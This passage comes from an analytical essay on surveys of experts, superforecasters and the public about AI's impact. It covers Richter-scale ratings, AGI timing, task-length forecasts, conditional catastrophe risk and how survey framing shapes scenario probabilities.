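The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. The repeated question was about AI's overall importance, not the three scenarios, and used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divide their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. Unlike the scenarios, the scale includes levels for people who expect AI to have little impact.

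On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or lower. Their total for levels 9 and 10 rose from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Unlike the total for levels 9 and 10, the expected level treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is hard to justify.

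Since the same people answered twice, the rise can't come from a change in who took part. That possibility complicates every comparison between rounds of the AI Impacts survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking one panel repeatedly may help to tell real changes of mind from noise. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. If participants had generally raised their forecasts, few would have made large moves down, so many of the large moves in both directions may be noise around a small real rise.

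The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it existed. They then gave quantiles for the year this would happen, assuming it did. This avoids the trouble with "after 2100 or never", because the first answer already accounts for that possibility. Asking directly for the probability of a majority verdict also helps avoid confusion with a share of votes.

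The median expert gave an 80% chance, and then a 25% quantile of 2039, a median of 2050 and a 75% quantile of 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 in its heading as the median forecast, without the condition. But half of 80% is only 40%. Spreading the probability evenly between 2050 and 2065, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

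Another question shows how soon a forecast about AI can go out of date. Panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year.

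Later surveys reused the three scenarios. In April, the Institute asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its post on the results leaves out the answers. In the next survey, it asked for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

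| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the last two rows. The ratio in the first row is about twelve, but answers this small may depend heavily on whether the question asks for percentages or odds.

Forecasters can estimate the risk under each scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is, but calculating an overall risk requires both. The rapid scenario adds its probability times 10% to the risk by 2100, which is 2.3 percentage points for Greta and zero for Hugo. An analyst who treated their identical vote shares as probabilities would calculate 2.3 points for both.

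### The scenarios in a survey of economists

Karger and colleagues ran their survey on the economic effects of AI from October 2025 to February 2026, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They kept the three scenarios and the advice that progress might be uneven, but asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match in 2030, which is closer to asking for a probability. In a related question from the same survey, they made the criterion explicit by asking for the probability that a scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The table compares the averages with LEAP's vote shares.

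| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (share of votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Every group in the newer survey gives the rapid scenario a lower figure. This could be because the newer survey asks which scenario will win, while LEAP asks what share of a panel will choose each one. An unlikely scenario will probably get some votes even if it doesn't come true. Suppose the AI experts in the table thought that 70% of a panel would choose the right scenario and that the rest would split evenly between the other two. Their probabilities would then turn into vote shares of 36% for slow progress, 40% for the middle scenario and 24% for rapid progress. LEAP's figure for rapid progress is almost exactly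 the same, but its figure for slow progress was only 28%. Something else must account for that gap, such as the different respondents or the months between the surveys.

Karger and colleagues still describe the results as the likelihood that each scenario will most closely match the real world. That description is accurate only for respondents who trust the panel to choose correctly, but it is more reasonable than describing a vote share that way. They also checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100%, and followed up with people whose answers were inconsistent.

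The first finding is that most respondents expected significant progress by 2030. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. This figure depends on the choice of scenarios. Two of the three count as significant progress, so a respondent with no opinion who split the probability evenly would have given them 67%. The economists clearly had opinions, since they put over three times as much probability on moderate progress as on rapid. But if the form had offered two scenarios below "moderate" instead of one, the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress might well have been under half.

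The Institute could test this on LEAP. The author who answered Bouchard said that the panel's surveys already included framing experiments and that the team would share more about them. The Institute's posts on the spring 2026 surveys report no results from these experiments.
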